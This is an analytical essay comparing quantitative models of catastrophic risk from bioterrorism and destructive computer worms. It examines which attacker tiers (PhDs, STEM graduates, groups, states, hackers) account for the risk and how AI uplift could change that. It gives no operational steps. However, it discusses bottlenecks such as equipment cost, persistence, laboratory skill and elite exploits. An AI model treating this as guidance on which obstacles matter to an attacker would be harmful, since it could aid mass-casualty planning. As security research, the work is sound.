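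Montague's conclusion therefore depends on a steeper curve, in which attackers below some minimum have practically no chance. If the chance of passing a step is x^s / (k^s + x^s), strong attackers start to gain on weak ones when s × N exceeds α, so one step with s = 5 has the same effect on that threshold as five steps with s = 1. Montague's argument for repeated testing suggests a steep curve, because someone who can afford only a small part of the programme may learn nothing useful. But he offers no measurements to support his figures for difficulty. His argument also covers only new organisms, and he accepts that known ones can be dangerous, though less so because doctors and officials understand them.

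A very hard step also limits how much AI can add by helping with the others. If all five steps were equally hard and AI made four of them effortless, expected successes would rise by a factor of more than 18. If the fifth step were 10,000 times harder than the others to begin with, the same help would raise expected successes by a factor of only about 2.3. Montague argues that the testing itself is limited by a shortage of data rather than of computing power or intelligence, and so expects AI to make little difference to it.

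Al Mauroni makes a related point about existing pathogens in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. He discusses five requirements for a biological weapon that the biological weapons scholar Milton Leitenberg set out in 2005. Mauroni grants that AI without safeguards could help with the middle three, but regards obtaining the right strain and dispersing it as big obstacles. If all five steps had been equally hard and AI removed three, two would remain. In the table, going from five steps to two quadruples expected successes and raises the share that come from attackers with resources below k from 6% to 50%. The increase would be smaller if the two remaining steps had been the hardest all along, as Mauroni suggests.

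### Willingness that differs between tiers

The table assumes that every attacker attempts an attack. In practice, willingness may rise or fall with resources. *Going Viral*, a Combating Terrorism Center study of bioterrorism after COVID-19, assumes that intent depends mainly on ideology and capability mainly on how a group is organised. It adds that the two are not independent, since an ideology can help or hinder a group in acquiring capabilities.

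If willingness to attack falls with resources as x^(−γ), the effect is the same as adding γ to α, because lower willingness reduces the number of active attackers in the same way as scarcity. With five steps and α = 1, raising γ from 0 to 1 moves the peak from x = 4 to x = 1.5.

Attacks with more steps require a larger difference in willingness to change which group contributes more. With two steps, the 9,000 attackers just below k and the 900 just above it contribute equally, so any difference in willingness decides which group contributes more. With five steps, the 9,000 would have to be ten times as willing as the 900 to contribute as much, and the 90,000 weakest would have to be about 9,000 times as willing.

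Willingness matters most for states, which have the greatest resources but may have little reason to attack. Montague thinks they mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. He therefore looks for a middle range of organisations that are large enough to pay for testing, small enough to escape notice and malevolent enough to want the result, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneesh movement in Oregon. If the nine strongest attackers in the table were states that would never attack, the total would fall by only 4% in the five-step version but by 44% in the version with one very hard step.

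*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) gives reasons not to assume that states would never be willing to attack. State programmes have long used advanced science to design agents unlike those in nature. The paper finds no evidence that any programme tried to build a weapon that could threaten humanity's survival, but warns that deterrence could create an incentive to build one if relations between states became less stable. A state programme could also cause an epidemic by accident, a risk that a model based only on willingness to attack would omit.

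### Steps that depend on one another

N in these formulas is the number of independent steps. Steps might not be independent even among attackers with the same resources, because some have better judgement or happen to have better access, which helps them throughout the attack.

If weak attackers each have a 10% chance of passing each of five independent steps, their overall chance of success is 0.001%. If instead the same 10% of the group pass every step and the rest pass none, the overall chance is 10%, or 10,000 times higher. For strong attackers with a 90% chance at each step, the same change raises the overall chance only from 59% to 90%. When one hidden factor decides success at every step, a five-step attack is as likely to succeed as a one-step attack, and large numbers of weak attackers matter much more.

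Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, shows how much estimated harm depends on multiplying the chances of success at each step of an attack. Walsh used data from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 participants, half of them with a chatbot's help, wrote plans for five stages of a biological attack. He treated experts' scores for the plans' accuracy as chances of success, multiplied the five together in 10,000 simulations, and assumed a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. Expected harm was 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

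OpenAI's researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Differences compound across steps, so an average gain of about 28% at each step is enough to produce Walsh's 3.4-fold increase, and random variation in the scores compounds along with any real effect. Walsh presents the figures as a demonstration and notes that writing a plan is different from carrying it out. The simulation also draws each step's score from its own distribution, so it can combine one participant's good plan for one step with another's bad plan for the next. Real attackers who are good at one step may well be good at the others.

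Walsh warns that a chain of steps can oversimplify an attack and that some attacks skip steps. He kept the steps the same with and without AI because AI tools in 2024 could not reliably replace any of them. That assumption has since become weaker. According to the summary of Moulange's interview with Wiblin, Moulange expects the range of possible attackers to expand dramatically as AI agents complete more of the laboratory workflow without human intervention. If AI reliably completes a step for everyone, that step no longer gives capable attackers an advantage and effectively stops counting towards N.

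### Which attackers dominate catastrophic biological risk?

Many people who worry about weak attackers expect the chain to get easier. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in David Thorstad's sceptical series *Exaggerating the risks*, argues that as biotechnology becomes more widely available, more of the people who might want to kill everyone will be able to use it. On this view, many individuals and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the technology, and bioterrorism has been rare and mostly ineffective because the technology was out of reach. States could build biological weapons more easily but would have strong reasons not to release them on purpose, so private groups could account for most of the risk even if each is far less capable than a state.

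Mauroni doubts attackers' motivation as well as their capability. He asks which existing terrorist groups have such goals, and why an angry loner would attempt a biological attack instead of buying a gun. He also sees little reason for states to use AI to develop new agents when older ones would serve their purposes. If few people want to carry out such an attack, making it easier adds little risk. The shortage of past attacks can't settle the disagreement, because either a lack of ability or a lack of interest would explain it.

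Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an article for TIME, argue that AI companies focus too much on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" model, leaving states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". They also want separate tests for chemical weapons, explosives and pathogens that do not spread between people, because the technical steps differ. In the simplified model, a shorter or easier chain of steps would give weak attackers a larger share of the risk, so a ranking of attackers for pandemics might not hold for these other weapons.

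Walsh mentions three historical cases: the Rajneesh movement's contamination of salad bars in 1984, Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to use anthrax in 1993 and the anthrax letters of 2001. Organised groups carried out the first two, and the suspected sender of the letters was one of the US government's leading anthrax experts. None of the attackers was a novice working alone or a state. This fits a peak in the middle of the range, but three cases is a very small sample, and none came close to causing a global catastrophe. Causing one would probably take stronger attackers, unless technology has since made the task much easier.

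## How does the bioterrorism estimate change with expertise, money and persistence?

GovAI's bioterrorism model covers individuals and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic with a virus they have made. Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He puts the baseline chance of such an attack at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI could teach laboratory skills and help plan the attack, the chance would rise to about 1% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000).

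The model's three education tiers contain about 150,000 biology PhDs, 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others. The PhDs are fewer than one in a thousand of these people but account for about three quarters of the baseline risk. With AI, people with STEM bachelor's degrees account for most of the risk.

### The six inputs

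For each tier j, the model multiplies four inputs. It adds up the tiers and multiplies the total by two inputs that are the same for everyone:

Expected annual deaths = E × D × Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼ × Oⱼ × Rⱼ)

- A is the number of people in the tier who can afford the equipment.
- L is laboratory success, the chance that someone could make a known virus in a working laboratory with no interference from the police.
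- O is operational success, the chance that someone who can do this would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as getting materials and avoiding detection.
- R is willingness, the chance that someone would spend at least a month on an attempt in a given year.
- E is the chance that releasing the virus starts an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20% (10% to 40%).
- D is the number of deaths if it does. He uses 2.5 million (100,000 to 10 million), based on natural epidemics.

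The table gives his central values and 90% ranges for the inputs that differ between tiers.

| Input | Biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can afford it | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
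| Willingness, per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |

The operational row in Righetti's summary tables gives success rates, although the tables label it as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped". The row shows about 67% for PhDs, which matches his section on this input, where 22,000 of the 33,000 PhDs who could make a virus would also succeed operationally. Taking the label literally would raise the total only from 0.15% to 0.17%, but it would make people with bachelor's degrees look like the largest source of risk, raising their share from 20% to 53%.

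The figure for the two lower tiers also varies within the report. The final figure in the text is 50%, but one summary table shows 33% and the other tables show 26%. At 50%, the baseline would be 0.19% and the estimate with AI would be about 2%.

The AI scenario assumes that, in a three-month laboratory trial, AI raises the share of STEM bachelor's graduates who can make a virus by ten percentage points, and that a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Righetti then raises the chance of laboratory success to 40% for PhDs, 11% for bachelor's graduates and 1% for others. He doubles the last two groups' willingness to attempt an attack, because more people might try one that is more likely to work. He leaves the chance of operational success unchanged, assuming that AI's help with planning roughly offsets the lower average ability of the extra people who could now make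 a virus.

### Each tier's share of the risk

Multiplying the central values gives the following shares.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the model | 0.07% | 9% | 91% | 220 million |
| People able to attack, baseline | 20% | 53% | 27% | 97,500 |
| Risk, baseline | 76% | 20% | 3% | 0.15% a year |
| People able to attack, with AI | 3% | 51% | 46% | 1.1 million |
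| Risk, with AI | 21% | 61% | 18% | 1.1% a year |

The model includes 133 people with bachelor's degrees for every PhD. Among those who could make a virus, the ratio is 6.7 to one, and among those who would also succeed operationally, it is 2.7 to one. Because PhDs are ten times as willing to attack, people with bachelor's degrees contribute about a quarter as much baseline risk as PhDs. With AI, they contribute nearly three times as much as PhDs.

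Righetti also reports that the simulated chance of an attack at baseline is 0.35% a year for the PhD tier, 0.1% for the bachelor's tier and 0.05% for others. These are 70%, 20% and 10% of the total, so the ranking does not depend on the rounding.

The rounded inputs reproduce the chance of an epidemic well, but multiplying them gives 3,800 expected deaths at baseline and 28,000 with AI, about twice the published figures. This is probably mainly because the published figures are medians from a simulation. If deaths in an epidemic follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a log scale) with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million, the median is 1 million and the mean is about 2.7 million. Righetti's 2.5 million is close to the mean, but the simulation's median result reflects the 1 million figure.

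This affects how to read "expected deaths", because a few very bad possibilities pull the mean well above the median. If the simulated results are also roughly lognormal, the width of the published ranges implies that the means are about four times the medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 57,000 with AI.

### How much depends on willingness

At baseline, people with PhDs make up only 20% of those who could carry out an attack. If all three tiers were equally willing to attack, people with PhDs would also account for 20% of the risk, and people with bachelor's degrees would account for 53%.

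Righetti thinks biologists are more likely to consider this kind of attack because they know it is possible, and more likely to try because they have a better chance of success. He cites the 2001 anthrax letters as an example. Four of the model's eleven reviewers argued instead that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalised, while two argued the opposite.

This disagreement changes the baseline much more than the effect of AI. If people with PhDs were only as willing as people with bachelor's degrees, the baseline would fall by more than two thirds, from 0.15% to 0.05%. The marginal risk in the AI scenario would fall by only about a tenth, because most of it comes from the other tiers.

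The overall level of willingness is also very uncertain. For PhDs, the top of the willingness range is 100 times the bottom, while the ranges for their number and their laboratory success each span a factor of ten. Righetti attributes the wide range in his results mainly to PhDs' willingness and the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic.

His rates imply quite frequent attempts. If people who would fail are as willing to try as those who would succeed, people in the three tiers would together make about 2.6 attempts a year, each lasting at least a month. About two of those would come from people with no STEM degree, who almost always fail.

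The appendix gives a much lower estimate of willingness, at one person in a billion each year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The model's rate for people with bachelor's degrees is about 30 times higher, which puts it outside that range. An arithmetic error may explain part of the gap. Righetti compares epidemic terrorism with plots to assassinate US presidents, and the main text gives the rate as 32 plots per 400 million person-years, while the appendix gives it as one. The appendix is right, because the 32 plots were spread over about 14 billion person-years (175 million adults over nearly 80 years).

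Using the appendix's rate only for people with bachelor's degrees would cut their share of the baseline risk from 20% to less than 1%. If AI still doubled their willingness, the estimate with AI would fall from 1.1% to about 0.5%.

### One change at a time

To compare the inputs on equal terms, the next table changes one thing about STEM bachelors and leaves the other tiers alone.

| Change to STEM bachelors | Effect on the input | Annual chance of an epidemic |
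|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.15% |
| All can afford the equipment | 20 million people become 33 million | 0.17% |
| Operational success matches PhDs' | 26% becomes 65% | 0.20% |
| All persist for a year | Laboratory success of 1% becomes 7% | 0.34% |
| Willingness matches PhDs' | 0.03 per million becomes 0.3 | 0.43% |
| Laboratory success matches PhDs' | 1% becomes 20% | 0.75% |

A 1% change in any of these inputs would have the same effect, so the results differ only because people with bachelor's degrees fall further short on some inputs than on others. Their laboratory success rate is a twentieth of the PhDs', but more than half of them can already afford the equipment.

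### Money

Righetti estimates that the equipment costs between $10,000 and $100,000, and that about 60% of people with a bachelor's degree or PhD and 30% of others could pay for it. He bases the percentages mainly on Americans' wealth, which he adjusts because graduates tend to be richer and terrorists tend to be young.

If everyone could afford the equipment, the number of people with PhDs or bachelor's degrees included in the estimate would rise by two thirds, and the number of others would more than triple. The baseline estimate would rise from 0.15% to 0.26%, and the estimate with AI from 1.1% to 2.2%. These are the largest increases that removing the equipment cost barrier could produce with the other inputs unchanged. The effect is larger with AI because the people least able to afford the equipment then account for more of the risk.

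Before those adjustments, about 75% of Americans have $10,000 available and about 50% have $100,000. Raising the cost tenfold, from $10,000 to $100,000, therefore removes only a third of the possible attackers, an elasticity of about −0.18. At that elasticity, cutting the cost by 10% would add about 2% to their number.

Righetti's model also filters for money when it scales American figures up to world totals. The United States has about one twenty-fifth of the world's population, but Righetti multiplies by only about four, because Americans have a much larger share of the world's wealth and education. For the tier with no STEM degree, this works mostly as a second filter for money. Removing both filters would expand that tier from 200 million people to about 4 billion, which would raise the baseline to about 0.35% and the estimate with AI to nearly 6%. Those figures rest on the implausible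 assumption that the world's poorest people would be as willing to attempt an attack, and as likely to succeed, as the people already in that tier. The calculation still shows that the small effect of money in the model depends on having already left out most of the world's population.

Money is also a threshold in the model, so someone with $1 million has no better chance than someone who can just afford the equipment. The extra money could, however, pay for skilled help, repeated attempts or years off work. Access to equipment and laboratories matters far more in Montague's estimate of 40 to 70 potential attackers. Righetti assumes that attackers buy their own equipment, and he includes the difficulty of setting up a laboratory unnoticed in operational success.

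His reviewers disagreed about how much money limits attackers. One asked why an attacker couldn't take out a loan. Another thought the cost of supplies was still a huge obstacle and would limit how much risk AI could add.

### Expertise

In the model, someone with a PhD is 20 times as likely to be able to make a virus as someone with a STEM bachelor's degree, and 400 times as likely as someone in the third tier. If everyone had the PhDs' 20% success rate and nothing else changed, the chance of an epidemic would be about 2.8% a year, 18 times the baseline. Removing the explicit money filter would raise it to only 1.7 times the baseline.

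The 20% figure is a compromise between very different estimates. An earlier study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience gave highly skilled individuals a 55% to 75% chance. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey that Righetti used for several inputs, implies about 11% once he allows for people who give up early. The baseline would be 0.10% with the 11% estimate and 0.42% with 65%, the midpoint of the earlier study's range.

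The higher figure would also leave less room for AI to improve a PhD's chance of success. The AI scenario assumes that a PhD's 20% chance doubles, but a 65% chance can rise by only about half before it reaches 100%. People with a bachelor's degree start at 1%, so they have much more room to improve.

The next table separates the changes in the AI scenario.

| Change | Annual chance of an epidemic |
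|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Willingness of the two lower tiers doubles | 0.19% |
| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.25% |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.27% |
| Bachelors' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| All three laboratory changes | 0.68% |
| All three laboratory changes and higher willingness | 1.13% |

Doubling people's willingness to attempt an attack adds only 0.04 percentage points on its own, but 0.45 points, nearly half of the marginal risk, once more people are able to succeed. The trial that defines the scenario would measure only laboratory skill, so the rest of the increase depends on a judgement about how people would respond to better odds of success. One reviewer considered raising the estimate of willingness but decided that doing so was too speculative.

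### Persistence

Persistence enters the equation through laboratory success rather than as a separate term. Someone who works for a year is more likely to succeed than someone who gives up after a month.

Righetti assumes that the number of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles. Of those who try for at least one month, 32% continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. He based this assumption on past terrorist plots and expert forecasts, then checked it against how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. His 90% range for the share remaining after each doubling is 35% to 70%.

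For STEM bachelors, the median answer in the survey was a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. A rough average combines these with the rate at which people give up:

(16% × 0.8%) + (8% × 3.5%) + (8% × 7%) = 0.97%

The calculation assumes that the 68% who stop before three months all fail, and its result is close to the model's 1%. The 8% who persist for at least a year account for 58% of the successes in this calculation and 63% in Righetti's own. He finds that people who persist for at least six months account for 85%.

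If everyone with a bachelor's degree who persisted for a year succeeded, and nobody else did any better than before, the average success rate would be only about 8.4%. The scenario's 11% success rate therefore requires AI to help people who give up fairly early.

If AI halved the time needed at every stage, the average success rate of attackers with bachelor's degrees would roughly double, because about twice as many people persist for half the time as for all of it. The rate would rise by about 40% with the slowest drop-out rate in the range and nearly triple with the fastest, although fewer attackers succeed to begin with when they drop out faster.

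The baseline estimate is less sensitive to persistence. Over the same range of drop-out rates, the average chance of success for attackers with bachelor's degrees varies from about 0.4% to 2.6%. If only this group's persistence changes, the chance of an epidemic varies from 0.13% to 0.20%, and the group's share of that chance varies from 9% to 39%.

All these figures assume that the three tiers are equally persistent. Righetti bases this partly on the survey, whose expert respondents expected only minor differences in persistence between experts and non-experts. He accepts that PhDs might persist longer because they think they are more likely to succeed. If people with bachelor's degrees gave up sooner because they thought success less likely, their baseline share would be closer to 9% than to 20%.

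The estimate with AI also depends on how long attackers persist. The trial would give each participant three months, a basic laboratory, $100,000 and a financial incentive to succeed. Righetti adds the trial's ten-point improvement to the 1% average, but that average includes the two thirds of attackers who would give up before three months. If AI added ten points only for those who lasted at least three months, the average would rise to about 4% instead of 11%, and the estimate with AI would be 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The true figure could be higher than 0.7%, because an AI system this helpful would probably also let some people succeed sooner or encourage them to continue.

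### The model's own sensitivity tests

Righetti ran the simulation with different values for the laboratory success rate of people with STEM bachelor's degrees and their willingness to attack. The baseline was 2,000 expected deaths a year. Raising only the success rate, to 10%, gave fewer than 10,000. Raising only willingness, to one per million (about 33 times the central value), gave fewer than 33,000. Raising both gave more than 100,000.

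These results follow from the bachelors' 20% share of the baseline. The formula for a change to one tier is 1 + share × (k − 1), so multiplying the bachelors' success rate by ten multiplies the total by about 2.8, and multiplying their willingness by 33 multiplies it by about 7.5. Making both changes multiplies the bachelors' contribution by about 330 and the total by nearly 70. At first the total grows much more slowly than the bachelors' risk because the PhDs' risk stays the same. Once bachelors account for nearly all the risk, the total grows almost in proportion to theirs.

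By the same formula, a fivefold rise in laboratory success among people with bachelor's degrees would multiply the total by 1.8. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* similarly associated a fivefold AI uplift in a future laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Changes that affect every tier equally do not change the shares. In a second scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. Righetti raises the assumed chance that a release starts an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and the assumed deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. The number of capable people stays the same and the annual chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach about 52,000 a year. In this scenario, the more dangerous virus accounts for more of the deaths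 AI adds than the increase in capable people does.

### What the reviewers estimated

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They gave a range for every input and saw what the model calculated from their answers. They then gave final estimates, which could differ from the model's.

| Estimate | Righetti | Median of all reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
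| Annual chance, with AI | 1% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Expected deaths, with AI | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and may have anchored on his estimates. Their individual answers varied widely, and for some inputs one reviewer's entire range lay above another's.

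The six experts expected AI to increase the number of capable attackers by less than Righetti did. Their median estimate rose from 75,000 without AI to 350,000 with it, less than fivefold, while Righetti's rose elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The experts put the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.2% without AI and 0.6% with it.

Reviewers also questioned the assumption that a successful attack is equally dangerous whoever carries it out. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave the three tiers different chances of starting an epidemic. One reviewer expected that biology PhDs could cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as people with STEM bachelor's degrees, partly because the PhDs would be better at choosing and handling a virus.

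A much smaller difference in deaths per attack would change which tier matters most. If an attack by a PhD caused four times as many expected deaths as an attack by anyone else, PhDs would still account for about half the expected deaths in the AI scenario. At ten times, they would account for 72%. The shift towards attackers with bachelor's degrees therefore depends on a less skilled attacker being able to cause nearly as much harm as an expert, which is assumed in the model but not tested there.

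### Groups and states outside the model

The limit of five people excludes all state programmes and organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo, which Righetti says spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. He focused on individuals because they are the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. He describes the result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these capabilities.

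Even a few groups could outweigh all the individuals at baseline. Suppose one organisation like Aum Shinrikyo tried to start an epidemic every 30 years. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience study gave "somewhat capable groups", with up to tens of relevant PhDs, a 40% to 50% chance of making such a virus. With a 45% chance, and the model's values for PhDs at the remaining steps, the annual risk from groups would be:

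1/30 × 45% × 65% × 20% = 0.2%

That is more than the 0.15% from everyone in the model. The frequency of one attempt in 30 years is invented, and such groups are too rare for anyone to estimate it well.

If AI did nothing for groups, the individuals' 1.1% in the AI scenario would be about six times the groups' 0.2%. Because a group already has a 45% chance of making the virus, AI could at most roughly double that chance. Groups would overtake individuals only if they also became more willing to attack, more successful at the remaining steps or able to make a deadlier virus.

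## Which attackers account for the risk in the computer worm model?

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another without its maker having to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti model worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of computers. Their main examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, both released in 2017. North Korea released WannaCry, which they estimate cost $1 billion to $4 billion. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread to other countries and cost about $10 billion.

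If AI stops improving, the model's estimates attribute nearly all the risk to states. Hobbyists and lone professionals are far more willing than states to release a worm, but they almost certainly can't build one. If AI makes them able to, the main source of risk could be lone professionals, criminal groups or states, depending on whose estimates go into the model and how much of the work AI does.

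### The model and the survey

For each tier, from hobbyists (TA1) to the leading states (TA5), the model multiplies two probabilities:

Chance of an attack by tier i = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker in the tier could launch a data-damaging worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker in the tier would launch one if able. The model combines the five results into the chance of at least one attack, then multiplies that chance by the damage, which is the same for every tier.

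To be capable, an attacker needs an "elite exploit" and must complete the other tasks, such as writing the part of the worm that damages data. An elite exploit is code that takes control of a computer remotely with administrator rights, requires no action by the user and works on more than 10 million systems. Halstead and Righetti regard the exploit as the main bottleneck. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly spent nearly a year developing EternalBlue, the exploit behind both 2017 worms.

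The authors made their own estimates and also ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters answered the first round in mid-2025. The capability and willingness figures below come from the second round, in December 2025 and January 2026, which only four experts and 13 superforecasters answered. Each expert median is therefore the midpoint between the two middle answers. The experts were a convenience sample, and some had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out the authors' estimates, which reduced anchoring, but they could not discuss their answers.

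### Willingness

The table gives the survey's rough count of attackers and the median estimates of willingness.

| Tier | Number of attackers | Authors | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1: hobbyist hackers | About 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| TA2: individual professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| TA3: criminal, terrorist and industrial espionage groups | 100–1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
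| TA4: states such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| TA5: the most capable states | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The largest disagreement is about TA3. Halstead and Righetti argue that criminal groups avoid worms because uncontrolled damage attracts the police and can embarrass the governments that shelter them. Starting in 2008, a Ukrainian gang's Conficker worm infected about 10 million computers, but the gang never used it for a major attack because the worm had drawn too much attention. Terrorist groups might be less cautious, but none has launched a major worm.

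They also estimate this chance by scaling down from the weaker tiers. If a TA3 group is as likely to be willing as an individual hacker, and there are 10 to 100 times fewer groups than hackers, the chance that at least one group is willing is roughly 2% to 17% a year.

The experts' answers imply that each group in TA3 is much more likely to be willing to attack than each individual in TA2. If attackers decide independently, an 85% chance of at least one willing attacker in TA2 corresponds to an average of 1.9 willing attackers, and a 60% chance in TA3 corresponds to 0.9. TA3 would then have about half as many willing attackers as TA2, although it has only about a hundredth as many potential attackers. Each group would therefore have to be nearly 50 times as likely to be willing as each individual. That is possible, since a group might hope to collect ransoms on a large scale, but the experts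 were not asked how likely any one attacker was to be willing, so they may not have noticed the implication.

### Capability

These are the median estimates of the chance that an attacker could complete each part of the work with 12 months of effort and no further progress in AI.

| Tier | Exploit: authors | Exploit: experts | Exploit: forecasters | Other tasks: authors | Other tasks: experts | Other tasks: forecasters |
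|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| TA2 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% | 8% | 0% | 7% |
| TA3 | 6% | 1% | 25% | 33% | 5% | 50% |
| TA4 | 33% | 27% | 70% | 100% | 55% | 95% |
| TA5 | 95% | 94% | 95% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

The three columns agree better on capability than on willingness, partly because the authors moved their less certain estimates towards the survey results.

Money is one of their reasons for ruling out the weakest tiers. They estimate that an elite exploit costs $100,000 to $1 million to develop, far more than TA1 and TA2 attackers can spend on an operation. But most of that cost is skilled labour, and a lone professional with a year free doesn't have to pay himself a salary. Market prices are stronger evidence that these attackers can't develop such exploits. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one, and if even a small fraction of the tens of thousands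 of TA2 hackers could produce them, the price would probably collapse.

The capability figures include only exploits that attackers develop themselves. A TA4 state with $10 million for an operation could also buy one, while a TA3 group with $1 million usually could not. The baseline may therefore understate what TA4 states can do.

The estimates also assume that weak attackers have more time than they do on RAND's scale. Their operations last days or weeks on that scale, but the survey asked what attackers in every tier could do in a year.

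### The baseline

Multiplying the medians gives each tier's annual chance of launching a worm.

| Tier | Authors | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TA2 | 0.007% | 0% | 0.03% |
| TA3 | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
| TA4 | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| TA5 | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| At least one attack | 4.2% | 38% | 26% |

These products only approximate the published results, which come from a simulation using the full range for each input, but they are still useful for comparing tiers. TA5 accounts for about two thirds of the baseline on the authors' figures and nearly four fifths on the experts' figures. On the forecasters' figures, TA3 and TA4 account for about 40% each.

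Two data-damaging worm attacks cost at least $1 billion each between 2009 and 2025, which Halstead and Righetti convert to a rate of about 13% a year. Their own total is a third of that rate, and the experts' total is three times that rate. Since both attacks relied on the same leaked exploit, it may be fairer to count them as one event, which would bring the historical rate closer to Halstead and Righetti's total. The experts' estimate of 32% a year for TA5, the leading states, fits the record especially poorly, because it implies that those states would have launched about five such worms over the period, when they launched one.

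Turning these probabilities into dollar estimates requires a figure for damage, which the survey did not cover. Halstead and Righetti set the upper limit at $150 billion, based on scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's. They give the lower limit as $10 billion in their discussion of damage but use $1 billion when they run the model. The midpoint on a log scale is $39 billion if the lower limit is $10 billion, and $12 billion if it is $1 billion. The choice therefore changes the typical damage about threefold, but it doesn't affect each tier's share.

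The calculations below assume that each attack causes $10 billion in damage, about the cost of NotPetya, so each percentage point of annual probability adds $100 million to expected damage per year. Baseline expected damage is then $420 million a year on the authors' figures, $3.8 billion on the experts' and $2.6 billion on the forecasters'.

### What changes with AI

In the uplift scenario, a study finds that AI enables 25% of TA2 attackers to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. Anyone can download the AI model, and it has no safeguards. Halstead and Righetti estimate that this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm, not counting any benefit to defenders. The top of each 90% range for expected damage is 10 to 100 times the bottom.

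The scenario specifies only what happens to TA2's ability to develop exploits. If nothing else changes, TA2's annual chance of an attack rises to 1.7% on the authors' figures (25% × 8% × 85%). It stays at zero on the experts' figures, because the median expert gives TA2 no chance of completing the other tasks. Even at $39 billion per attack, the authors' figures would give a marginal risk of only about $0.6 billion a year. The published range therefore seems to depend on AI helping other tiers too, or with more of the tasks.

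A TA3 team would plausibly do much better than a TA2 individual. If ten professionals each had an independent 25% chance of developing an exploit, there would be a 94% chance that at least one succeeded. Halstead and Righetti also expect, plausibly, that an AI system good at writing exploits would probably be good at writing the rest of the worm, since both draw on general coding ability.

The next table shows two illustrative versions. In the "exploits" version, the chance of developing an exploit rises to 25% for TA2, 90% for TA3 and 100% for TA4 and TA5. In the "whole worm" version, AI also lets those four tiers complete all the other tasks. TA1 stays at zero in both.

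| Tier | Authors: exploits | Authors: whole worm | Experts: exploits | Experts: whole worm | Forecasters: exploits | Forecasters: whole worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA2 | 1.7% | 21% | 0% | 21% | 1.7% | 25% |
| TA3 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 54% | 41% | 81% |
| TA4 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 31% | 57% | 17% | 18% |
| TA5 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 34% | 35% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| At least one attack | 9.6% | 29% | 56% | 90% | 54% | 89% |

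By the authors' figures, TA4 gains most if AI helps only with exploits, and TA2 gains most if it helps with the whole worm. By the experts' figures, TA4 gains most from help with exploits alone, and TA3 from help with the whole worm. By the forecasters' figures, TA3 gains most in both cases. TA5 gains almost nothing by any of these figures because the states in this group can already build a worm.

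TA1, the hobbyist tier, could matter if AI helped hobbyists at all. At least one hobbyist is almost certain to be willing to attack, so each percentage point added to the probability that hobbyists are capable would add nearly a percentage point to that tier's chance of an attack.

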